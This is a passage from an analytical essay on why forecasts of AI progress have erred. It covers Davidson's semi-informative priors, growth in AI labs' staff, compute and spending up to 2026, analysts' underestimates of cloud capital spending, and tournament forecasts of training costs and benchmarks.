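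*Lognormal Jobs* describes how exponential growth in computing power could produce only steady change. Suppose the computing power needed to replace people in each job varies over many orders of magnitude, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold increase in computing power then lets computers do another band of jobs. Across the broad middle of the curve, these bands are of similar size, so computers displace people at a roughly constant rate.

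In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson also explained why he trusts his question over a direct one about dates. He pointed to the gap between the dates researchers give for tasks and for occupations. He thinks people answer abstract questions about the far future with simple theories and neglect the obstacles, while someone who has spent 20 years on one set of problems knows exactly which ones remain unsolved. But he added that past experience is a guide only while the field's problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar.

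Neither side's case is conclusive. Xu and Shulman treat compute as the input that matters. One could object that even unlimited compute would be useless to researchers who didn't know what to do with it, so the 10⁵³ may have accumulated during the wait without being required. But progress would then depend on some other input, such as the number of researchers, and a forecaster would still have to ask how fast that input will grow.

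Hanson's steady pace has predicted poorly for language, where it is easiest to check. On a straight line, Cardie's 2013 figure of 20% for language puts human-level ability at around 2093, which looks far too late given the language models of the 2020s. Growth in effort is one possible reason. Another is that deep learning changed the field's tools, which would violate Hanson's condition even if effort had not grown.

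### Counting attempts instead of years

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough treatment of this choice of units. Davidson asked what chance someone should give artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036 if they knew only how long and how hard people had been trying to build it. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how capable existing systems are, so his probabilities are a starting point and not a full forecast.

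He treats research as a series of attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success, and every failure lowers the estimate of that chance. In his main version, if the first attempt had a 1-in-X chance and n attempts have failed, the chance of success within the next m attempts is

m / (X + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule, which mathematicians commonly use for such cases, amounts to setting X = 2. If each year since the field began in 1956 counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020, and the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/81, or 20%. But Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the rule would also have given the founders of AI a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. After looking at how long other ambitious technologies took, Davidson preferred X = 300, which gives 16/379, or about 4%.

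Davidson first counted each calendar year as one attempt, then redefined an attempt as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. If the number of researchers grows at a steady exponential rate, every year contains the same number of attempts, so counting attempts works like counting years, except that a faster-growing field gets more attempts per year. Davidson assumed that his calendar-year estimate already reflected typical growth, which he took to be 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. That rate gives about four attempts a year. For AI he used 11%, based on the growth in published papers, which gives more than ten.

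The chance of AGI by 2036 then rises from 4% to 8%. The rise is limited partly because fast growth also means more past failures, about 670 by 2020 instead of 270. If AI research had grown at only 3% a year, below the typical rate, the chance would have been 3.2%, lower than when counting calendar years. At 21% growth, it would have been 11%.

Davidson's other alternative defines an attempt as a 1% increase in the compute used to develop the largest AI system so far. His central estimate then rises to 15%, partly because he gives half the weight to versions that start counting attempts much later than 1956. If the count starts in 1956, the result depends heavily on future spending. In one typical case, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if the largest training run by then costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. GPT-3, for comparison, had cost about $4.6 million to train. A forecaster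 who underestimated future spending could therefore nearly halve the probability without being wrong about AI itself.

Davidson warns against counting growth twice. Someone who chose a calendar-year probability while already expecting researchers and compute to increase quickly should give the calendar-year calculation more weight, because that probability already accounts for the growth. His overall estimate of the probability of AGI, which combines the three ways of counting and allows some chance that AGI is impossible, was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

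### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Many forecasters fit an exponential curve, rather than a straight line, to past performance and extend it. Such a curve already includes past growth in inputs, so the argument against counting in calendar years applies less to their forecasts.

Suppose research effort grows at a continuous 20% a year and research returns are 0.5, which means that a 1% rise in effort eventually improves performance by 0.5%. Performance then grows at a continuous 10% a year. Starting from an index of 100, it reaches 165 after five years. A forecaster who extends today's pace in a straight line adds 10 points a year and predicts 150. One who fits an exponential trend correctly predicts 165 without knowing anything about effort or returns.

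If growth in effort instead doubles to 40% a year on the day of the forecasts, performance grows at 20% a year and reaches 272. Both forecasts are then far too low, and the exponential one misses by 107 points. Steady growth in effort leaves only the straight-line forecast too low, because inputs make an exponential forecast too low only when their growth speeds up.

Forecasts can also be too early if growth in effort slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links the exponential rise in AI time horizons to growth in compute. Extending the trend gives 2029 as the date when AI will complete month-long tasks half the time. Using OpenAI's past spending on compute and the company's own projections to 2030, the paper estimates that slower compute growth would delay this to 2033. The delays are longer for longer tasks and for higher standards of reliability, though the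 scenario is mainly illustrative.

Some careful trend forecasts have so far predicted slower progress than actually occurred. In March 2025, Todd projected what AI capabilities would be by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and by October 2026 he judged those numbers too slow. If he drew the trends correctly, steady growth in inputs cannot explain the error, so either inputs grew faster than before or each unit of effort achieved more.

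## How fast researchers, funding and computing power in AI have grown

Davidson's figure of 11% a year for growth in AI research came from counts of published papers. Growth has been much faster at the companies that build the strongest AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have doubled or nearly tripled their staff each year, and tripled or quadrupled their spending on compute.

### Staff

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported at the time that Anthropic had grown from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 late that year. The company had about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which draws on the company's filing for its stock-market listing. Its staff more than tripled in both 2023 and 2024, and has since grown slightly more slowly, by a factor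 of about 2.7 a year.

OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 late that year and about 4,500 in March 2026, a little more than doubling each year. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Fortune (2026), it planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would keep the growth rate about the same. Google DeepMind started larger and grew more slowly, by about 40% a year up to 2025.

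These counts are rough. TrueUp, which tracks technology companies, put OpenAI at about 7,000 employees in July 2026, up 90% in a year. Both that figure and the March one could be right only if OpenAI had grown by more than half in four months. More likely, the two sources count different people, since some market-research counts for OpenAI were already about 7,400 in 2025. The sources' growth rates (1.9 and roughly 2.1 times a year) are closer than their headcounts. Epoch AI also warns that a newly reported figure can be months old.

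A bigger problem is that many of these employees do no research. Denain and Hutcheson examined the companies' vacancies in March 2026 for *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026). Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related roles had risen within a year from 17% to 31% of vacancies at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Vacancies are an imperfect guide to hiring, because one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none.

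Still, the effect on the number of researchers could be large. Anthropic's growth rate implies that it had about 1,960 employees in September 2025. If 40% of them were researchers, and so were 12% of the 3,340 people it added over the next year, the number of researchers would have risen from about 780 to 1,190, or by 50%, while total staff rose by 170%. The 40% is only an assumption, but any company that hires mostly salespeople will add fewer researchers than its headcount growth suggests.

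Staff counts are even harder to compare between companies. Epoch AI counts full-time, permanent staff and leaves out part-time contractors, such as data labellers. For Google it counts the main AI division, so it may leave out support staff of the kind it includes for OpenAI. Companies also differ in how much work they outsource. Staff counts exclude AI agents, though in OpenAI's research organisation agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*.

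Growth in company headcounts also overstates growth in the field. When a researcher moves from a university to Anthropic, Anthropic's staff grows by one but the number of AI researchers stays the same. The move may still speed up progress if the researcher gets far more compute in the new job.

Counts of papers and authors cover the whole field, but they have their own faults. Papers arrive in bursts before conference deadlines, so a moved deadline can shift a large batch from one year to the next. The leading companies publish less than they used to, so the counts miss part of their growth. Papers are also becoming easier to write. In mathematics, the share of preprints (papers posted before journal review) that acknowledge the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the same is happening in machine learning, the number of papers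 could jump without more researchers.

### Money

Spending on compute has grown faster than staff. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew unevenly. It reached $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 total, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. This implies that the company spent about $2.4 billion in 2024, which was more than five times the 2023 total. Growth sped up again in 2026, and by the third quarter the annual rate of spending was about 5.5 times the 2025 total.

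OpenAI's spending has risen more steadily. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) put OpenAI's expected cloud bill for 2025 at more than $15 billion, about three times the 2024 figure. Epoch AI reported in September that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the expected 2025 bill.

These figures cover the running cost of compute, which OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent. They leave out the upfront cost of building data centres, which falls largely on the big cloud companies. Those companies' capital spending was on course to reach $770 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Google and Meta own much of their computing equipment, so outsiders cannot easily produce comparable figures for them.

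Much of the compute also goes to serving customers rather than to research. Before Anthropic published its accounts, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $4.1 billion on compute for training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so roughly 60% went to developing models. The split has probably changed since, because Anthropic's revenue rose about 1,200% in the year to September 2026. If development's share had fallen to 40% by the third quarter of 2026, spending on development would have grown about 3.6-fold from the 2025 level, instead of 5.5-fold.

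Fundraising is a worse measure of research. Pasricha reported that by late 2023 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion and OpenAI $11 billion. By September 2025, Epoch AI had identified nearly $100 billion of debt and equity funding across all the leading AI companies. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at once (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Anthropic had raised a total of $141.1 billion by the end of June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*.

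The total Anthropic had raised therefore grew about 20-fold in two and a half years, or 3.3 times a year. But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, pointed out that the company still had $131 billion of this money. It had spent only about $10 billion more than it had earned. The funding rounds of 2026 can hardly explain the AI systems of 2026, except by letting companies sign larger contracts for compute. Using funds raised to measure research effort would overstate its recent growth, because little of the new money had yet been spent on research.

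Spending on staff is an imperfect measure of growth in the number of researchers, because companies may spend much more without hiring many more people. OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and staff costs of £258 million, or about £2.3 million per employee, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). If a company doubles both its staff and their average pay, its wage bill quadruples. Adjusting for general inflation would barely help, because pay in AI has risen much faster than other prices.

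### Compute

Compute is a more direct measure than money of the resources researchers use. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train the largest AI models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, it rises tenfold about every 18 months. The pace was similar for large language models, for the ten largest models at any time, and for the top models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI could not rule out that growth had sped up, but it also found signs of a slowdown.

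Training compute can grow faster than spending because computation gets cheaper. If its price falls tenfold every 7.7 years, as Xu and Shulman assumed, a dollar buys about 35% more each year. Spending then has to grow only about 3.3 times a year for compute to grow 4.5 times a year. Developers can also make the final training run larger by training for longer on the same chips.

The largest training run is only part of a company's research, which also uses compute for small experiments, failed runs and tests of new methods. If a company moved half its compute from one giant run to thousands of experiments, it might be doing just as much research, or more, but the compute used in its largest training run would fall.

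The world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the global computing capacity of all AI chips in use was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. By late October, it estimated that the capacity of chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. The two estimates are not directly comparable, but the October analysis shows that sales surged in 2023 and grew more slowly from 2024.

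Counting chips alone would understate the growth in computing power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Epoch AI therefore measures computing power in multiples of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and calls the unit an H100-equivalent. This measure can still miss improvements. In one year, for example, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

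Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the leading developers have less than half of all AI compute. It estimated that OpenAI's data centres had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A single developer's compute can therefore grow much faster than the world's supply for a while, as the developer takes a larger share of it.

### How the rates compare

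| Input | Period | Growth per year | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI papers (Davidson's estimate) | before 2021 | 1.11× | – |
| OpenAI staff | late 2023 to March 2026 | about 2.1× | about 4,500 |
| Anthropic staff | end of 2024 to September 2026 | 2.7× | 5,300 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2024 to 2026 | 2.5× | – |
| Total funds raised by Anthropic | late 2023 to June 2026 | about 3.3× | $141.1 billion |
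| OpenAI compute spending | 2024 to 2026 | about 3× | about $50 billion committed for 2026 |
| Anthropic compute spending | 2023 to 2026 | about 4× | nearly $40 billion, annualised |
| Compute for the largest training runs | 2010 to 2024 | 4–5× | – |

Money and compute have grown faster than staff at both companies, and the gap is probably wider if only researchers are counted. Anthropic spent about $1.4 million on compute in 2023 for each person it employed late that year. By September 2026 the annual rate was about $7.5 million per employee. The typical researcher there probably has several times as much compute as in 2023, even if a good part of the increase goes to serving customers.

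Effort-based extrapolation depends heavily on which input is used to measure effort. In the earlier example, a goal needs 40 years of work at today's effort. If effort grows by 11% a year, the rate for Davidson's papers, the field reaches the goal in about 16 years. If it grows by 50% a year, as in the example of Anthropic's researchers, that takes seven years. It takes less than four years if effort grows 2.7 times a year, like Anthropic's total staff, and about three if it grows 4 times a year, like the company's compute spending. A forecaster who accepts that inputs are growing still has to decide which one limits progress, and that choice can move the forecast date by more than a decade.

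How much more a researcher can do with five times the compute also matters. The extra chips may help a lot if progress is limited by experiments, but add little if it is limited by good ideas.

A correctly drawn exponential trend will be too low only if the growth rate of inputs rises. Chip sales surged in 2023 and have grown more slowly since. OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled each year since 2024, and staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic have grown at a steady or slightly falling rate. The clearest recent accelerations are in fundraising and in Anthropic's compute spending, both in 2026.

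Todd's trend projections from March 2025 turned out too slow. The 2026 acceleration may explain some of the error for one company's systems, but it came late in the period he was forecasting, and part of it went to serving customers. There is little sign that inputs across the whole field sped up enough after March 2025 to explain the rest of the error, though the best estimates of training compute stop in 2024.

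### Why these rates cannot last

An AI developer cannot increase its share of the world's chips indefinitely. Suppose a developer uses 5% of all AI compute and grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold. Its share rises to 8% after one year and 13% after two, and it would need every AI chip in the world in a little over six years. After that it could grow only as fast as the total. Several developers competing for the same chips would reach the limit sooner. Epoch AI argues that with capital spending on AI already close to $1 trillion a year, speeding up production enough to avoid such a slowdown would require dramatic changes to the economy.

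Chip production also has physical bottlenecks. In 2025, manufacturers had enough processors but were short of high-speed memory and capacity for advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors into one unit.

Money is a less immediate limit. Anthropic has signed long-term purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About half of that falls due by the end of 2030. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year from the current $40 billion, it would get through that half in about two years. Continuing at that pace until 2030 would require contracts many times larger. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on compute. This judgement concerns the near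 future and does not settle how long investors and customers can keep tripling or quadrupling what they pay.

The companies' revenue has so far kept up. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026. They note that growth may have slowed within 2026, since the first doubling of the year took about three months and the next about four. If revenue at the leading AI companies kept tripling each year, it would equal the size of the world economy in about six years. You and Bye do not consider this a reasonable forecast, and argue that within six years either growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the economy.

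If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would pass the world's entire 2025 output of $118 trillion in mid-2032. OpenAI's, growing threefold a year from $50 billion, would pass it about a year later.

Projected staff numbers take longer to become implausible. If Anthropic's staff kept growing 2.7-fold a year, it would have about 280,000 employees in September 2030, more than most of the largest technology companies have today. Three years later it would have 5.5 million, more than twice as many as Walmart, the world's largest private employer, and by early 2041 its staff would equal the world's population.

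That is a year before the median date for high-level machine intelligence in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers. Anyone forecasting into the 2040s therefore has to assume that growth in inputs will slow a great deal. For a forecast to 2028, a sudden slowdown and another two years of tripling are both possible.

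## Whether forecasters foresaw the growth

Inputs to AI research grew quickly, but that made forecasts wrong only if the forecasters expected slower growth. Some forecasters predicted inputs as well as AI performance, so their expectations can be checked. The results conflict. Financial analysts have badly underestimated AI spending since 2024, and participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated the cost of the largest training run. But forecasters on Metaculus overestimated growth in compute and publications, and still underestimated benchmark scores.

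### Capital spending by the cloud companies

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, on a smaller scale, Oracle pay for most of the large AI data centres. Wall Street analysts forecast these companies' capital spending, and the average of their forecasts is called the consensus. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied growth of roughly 20% for the year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Spending grew by more than 50% in each year.

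The yearly totals below come from the investment company Vanguard.

| Year | Capital spending | Growth | Growth analysts expected in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | – | – |
| 2021 | $131 billion | 35% | – |
| 2022 | $159 billion | 21% | – |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | – |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 56% | about 20% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 73% | about 20% |
| 2026 (estimate) | $777 billion | 87% | about 31% |
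| 2027 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | about 42% | – |
| 2028 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion | about 9% | – |
| 2029 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | about −8% | – |
| 2030 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion | about 9% | – |

The 2026 total is still partly an estimate, although Vanguard labels it as actual spending. By the end of September the four largest companies had spent just over $515 billion, and they planned to spend $720–740 billion in the full year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

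If spending had risen 20% in 2024, it would have reached $185 billion. The companies spent 30% more than that, and in 2025 they spent 44% more than a 20% rise would have produced. For 2026, Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reported a consensus forecast of $667 billion, which analysts had raised by $127 billion in a few weeks. Their forecast at the start of the year was therefore about $540 billion, and Vanguard's estimate is 44% above that.

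Forecasts made two years ahead were much worse. Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle* puts the late-2025 consensus forecast for 2026 spending at about $518 billion, 65% higher than at the start of 2025. Analysts had therefore begun 2025 expecting about $314 billion. The companies now seem likely to spend about two and a half times that.

The analysts kept expecting growth to fall back rather than continue at its recent rate. If they had applied 2024's growth rate to 2025, they would have predicted $377 billion, much closer to the true figure than $289 billion. Applying 2025's rate to 2026 would have given $718 billion. In late 2025, when quarterly spending was 75% higher than a year earlier, they expected growth to slow to 25% by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, spending at the four largest companies was up 84%.

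The companies underestimated their own spending too, though by less. In January 2026 their plans for the year added up to at least $640 billion, including Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft. By October the total was about 14% higher, even though Microsoft had just cut its figure by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity.

Analysts have already raised their forecasts for 2027 by far more than usual. Barron's calculated in *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) that estimates for the 2027 fiscal year had risen by an average of 183% across the five companies, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from $82 billion to $301 billion.

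Most forecasters still expect a slowdown. In November the bank UBS predicted that AI capital spending, measured more broadly, would rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.4 trillion in 2027 but only $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. Growth has to slow eventually, but for three years analysts have expected the slowdown too soon.

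### From capital spending to AI research

Capital spending is a rough measure of AI investment because it includes spending unrelated to AI and leaves out private companies and most of the world outside the United States. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) isolates the AI part by subtracting what each large cloud company spent in 2022, since it attributes nearly all the increase since then to AI.

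Applying this method to Vanguard's totals makes the analysts' errors look larger. The table compares the increase in spending over the 2022 level of $159 billion with the increase the January forecasts implied.

| Year | Implied by January forecast | Actual or latest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $26 billion | $82 billion | 3.2 |
| 2025 | $130 billion | $257 billion | 2.0 |
| 2026 | $381 billion | $618 billion | 1.6 |

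The 2024 ratio is the least reliable, because a small change in the forecast would change it a lot. Still, analysts seem to have missed between a third and two-thirds of the AI investment in each of these years.

The money also takes time to affect research. In the third quarter of 2026, about 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went into data centres rather than the machines inside them, and an unfinished data centre can't be used to train models. The analysts' errors don't show what AI forecasters assumed, either. A superforecaster predicting a mathematics score may never have seen the Wall Street consensus, or may have disagreed with it.

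### The cost of the largest training run

The 2022 tournament provides better evidence, because its participants forecast an input as well as AI performance. The organisers asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would have cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Participants could revise their answers until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $60 million. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* (2023) compares these forecasts with figures from Epoch AI. Based on an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, Epoch AI put the cost of the largest reasonable training run in 2023 at $60 million. By that estimate, developers had passed the superforecasters' median and matched the experts' at least a year before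 the deadline. Epoch AI also estimated that the cost was growing by 34% to 91% a year. At those rates, the largest run of 2024 would have cost about $80–115 million, or two to three times what the superforecasters expected.

The longer-term forecasts were even further below the trend. Superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050 implied growth of 6–11% a year, and experts' answers implied 6–20%. At 11% a year, $35 million would become only about $530 million by 2050, though some slowdown over such a long period is reasonable. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* includes a question about the cost of the most expensive training run of a single year, which resolved at $178 million, above the median forecast of $128 million.

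The tournament's question was about cost rather than the number of operations. A few months later, Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, a project on long-run trends, covered operations. Its report came out in February 2023. For the largest training run by 2025, the median professional forecaster predicted 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations and the median member of the public predicted 6.6 × 10²⁵. Google's Gemini Ultra used about 5 × 10²⁵ in 2023, and xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. The professionals' forecast was too low by a factor of about 17, and the public's by about eight.

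The tournament's teams had thought about growth. Their written reasons, which Hadshar quotes, were mostly arguments that it had stopped:

- Training costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for several years.
- Meta and Google were cutting costs, and one team thought the days of "easy money" might be over.
- Research at DeepMind had suggested that very large models would run short of training data, so developers would build smaller ones.
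- Cheaper chips and better algorithms would reduce the bill for any given system.

One team checked an older projection of rapid growth, under which the largest experiment in 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, so the team reasonably concluded that the projection had failed. Participants who expected higher costs pointed to competition between wealthy companies, and their reasoning proved more accurate.

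Both these teams and the Wall Street analysts knew the field was growing but expected the growth to end, so reminding them that budgets were rising would not have helped much. The growth explanation can still hold, because it requires only that forecasters expected too little growth, whatever their reason.

### How much the low input forecasts mattered

Hadshar also put the tournament's answers into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which uses spending, algorithmic progress and other inputs to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. For this comparison, AI counts as transformative if world output in one year is more than 15% above its previous record.

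| Source of inputs | Median arrival | Chance by 2070 (model) | Chance by 2070 (participants' direct answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults | 2036 | 76% | – |
| Superforecasters | 2065 | 53% | 3.75% |
| Experts | 2052 | 65% | 16% |

Replacing Epoch AI's figures with the superforecasters' makes the median date 29 years later. Growth in spending accounts for the largest share of the difference, followed by slower algorithmic progress.

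But the superforecasters' direct answer was far more sceptical than the model's result using their own numbers. Their answer was about 72 percentage points below the model's default result. Correcting their inputs closes 23 points of that gap, and the other 49 come from something else, such as doubts that more compute would produce transformative AI at all. For the experts, inputs account for only 11 points of a 60-point gap.

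This split is like rerunning a forecast with the true inputs, but nobody knows the outcome yet, so it divides a disagreement between forecasters and a model that may be wrong. Still, it suggests that people who expected too little spending can have other, larger reasons for expecting slow progress.

### Metaculus forecasters expected too much input growth

The clearest evidence against the growth explanation is a tournament that Metaculus ran for Open Philanthropy, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) sorted the questions into four groups: benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of papers in particular subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

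Each forecast assigned probabilities to a range of possible values. Prieto found the percentile of the forecast at which the actual result fell. If forecasters are unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly over many questions, with about a tenth of the results in each tenth of the percentile scale. Too many high percentiles mean that progress was faster than predicted, and too many low ones mean it was slower. Prieto reversed the scale for measures on which a lower number is better.

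Across all the questions, the percentiles were consistent with an even spread, because opposite errors in different groups of questions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but by no more than chance could explain.

Prieto's 95% confidence interval for the benchmark group's average percentile did not overlap with the intervals for computing power or publications. In a regression comparing the groups, results also fell at significantly lower percentiles in each of the other three groups than in the benchmark group (p < 0.01).

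If these were the inputs that mattered, misjudging their growth would have raised the forecasts, so it could not explain why they were too low. Suppose a forecaster expects computing power to double and predicts a score of 60%, but computing power rises by only 50% and the score reaches 70%. Rerunning the forecast with the true, smaller increase might give 57%, which is further from the actual score. Misjudged inputs would then account for minus three points of the 10-point error, and everything else for plus 13.

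Prieto also found that forecasts for about two years ahead scored no worse than those for less than one year ahead. Errors from ignoring growth should be larger for longer-range forecasts, so this is weak evidence against the growth explanation. But growth has only a small effect over two years, which might not be detectable with 69 questions.

### Whether those questions measured AI inputs

Prieto doubted that the questions were very informative about inputs to AI. Some of the computing questions were about the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. These machines mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top ones lacked the graphics processors that developers use to train AI.

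The later Metaculus project supports this doubt, because its forecasters overestimated supercomputer performance but greatly underestimated AI compute. They expected the fastest supercomputer of 2025 to perform 4.1 to 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, but it performed 1.8 × 10¹⁸. They underestimated the compute used in the largest AI training run by a factor of 8 to 17.

The supercomputer ranking is only part of the explanation. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* covered AI training directly. A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. In one round, the median forecast was about 17,000, roughly 26% above the result of 13,500. In later rounds, the record Metaculus used reached 31,700 and then 321,000. At least once before that tenfold jump, then, forecasters overestimated growth in training compute, the input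 on which the growth explanation depends.

The publication counts are weaker evidence because, as Prieto points out, counts over about six months may depend more on the conference calendar than on growth in the field.

Prieto's most important caveat is that most of the questions closed before, or very soon after, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they mostly measure what people expected before the boom. On average, the forecasts did only slightly better than spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, and they scored well below other numerical forecasts on Metaculus. Prieto found no bias in either direction in forecasts on an earlier, smaller set of Metaculus questions about AI.

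The tournament therefore shows that people can underestimate benchmark scores while expecting plenty of growth in computing and research activity, but it does not show that forecasters foresaw the budgets of OpenAI or Google.

### Misses before and during the spending surge

If unexpected growth in inputs caused the large benchmark misses, those misses should have come when inputs grew faster than expected. The misses of 2021–22, such as the one by Hypermind's forecasters on MATH, came too early to fit this explanation. The cloud companies' spending grew by 35% in 2021 and 21% in 2022, then fell slightly in 2023. Anyone who had extended the 2021 growth rate would have overestimated 2022 spending.

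One developer's very large training run can raise the best score without noticeably raising the field's total spending. GPT-4's estimated cost of $60 million was about six times what the tournament's teams thought normal, and the estimate is for 2023, when the cloud companies' total spending fell. But even tenfold growth in effort over a year would only halve the time that a fixed amount of work takes. For 2021–22, unexpected growth in the field's spending explains little or none of the error, though unexpected compute in a single system could explain some of it.

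The 2022 tournament falls between the two periods. Its participants made their final forecasts just before a year in which spending was flat, after which it rose by 56% and 73%. They underestimated both the cost of training and the scores that AI reached, which makes this the best example so far of the same people making both mistakes. The Direct Approach comparison gives a reason to doubt that the first mistake caused most of the second. Minerva's MATH score, which surprised the superforecasters, gives another, because it came before the surge began.

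The forecast errors of 2024–26, on FrontierMath, time horizons and open problems in mathematics, occurred while spending was far above what analysts had predicted. That timing is consistent with the growth explanation, but also with any other change in those years. The explanation also fits 2025 poorly, because cloud companies spent 44% more than the consensus had implied, yet the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were mostly accurate on benchmarks. A delay could explain this, if companies used the machines they bought in 2025 to train the systems of 2026. FrontierMath scores did rise steeply in 2026.

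Spending growth alone cannot explain the largest recent forecast error. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 29 years, but it took 21 months. If the problem needed 29 years of work at the 2024 level of effort, solving it in 21 months would have required about 17 times that level on average. The cloud companies' spending averaged about 2.4 times its 2024 level over those months, enough for roughly four years of work. Even if effort had grown fourfold a year, like Anthropic's compute spending, it would have completed only about seven and a half years of work. The researchers must also have overestimated how much work the problem needed or underestimated what each unit of effort would achieve.

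## How much progress more researchers and money produce

Fourfold growth in effort would have done seven and a half years of mathematical work in 21 months only if each unit of effort had achieved as much as the one before. Economists who study research usually assume that each added unit achieves less, because extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work and problems get harder as a field advances.

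### A model of research

A standard model in growth economics puts both effects into one formula:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, for example the number of transistors that fit on a chip. S is research effort, and θ is a constant that reflects how productive research is in that field.

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the technology's rate of improvement. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises that rate by only 68%, because some of them duplicate others' work.

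The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team can improve the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team's yearly percentage improvement halves each time the technology becomes twice as good.

Suppose effort grows at a steady rate g_S, and call the technology's own growth rate g_A. Each year, rising effort pushes g_A up by λ × g_S percent, while rising difficulty pulls it down by β × g_A percent. The two cancel when

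g_A = (λ/β) × g_S

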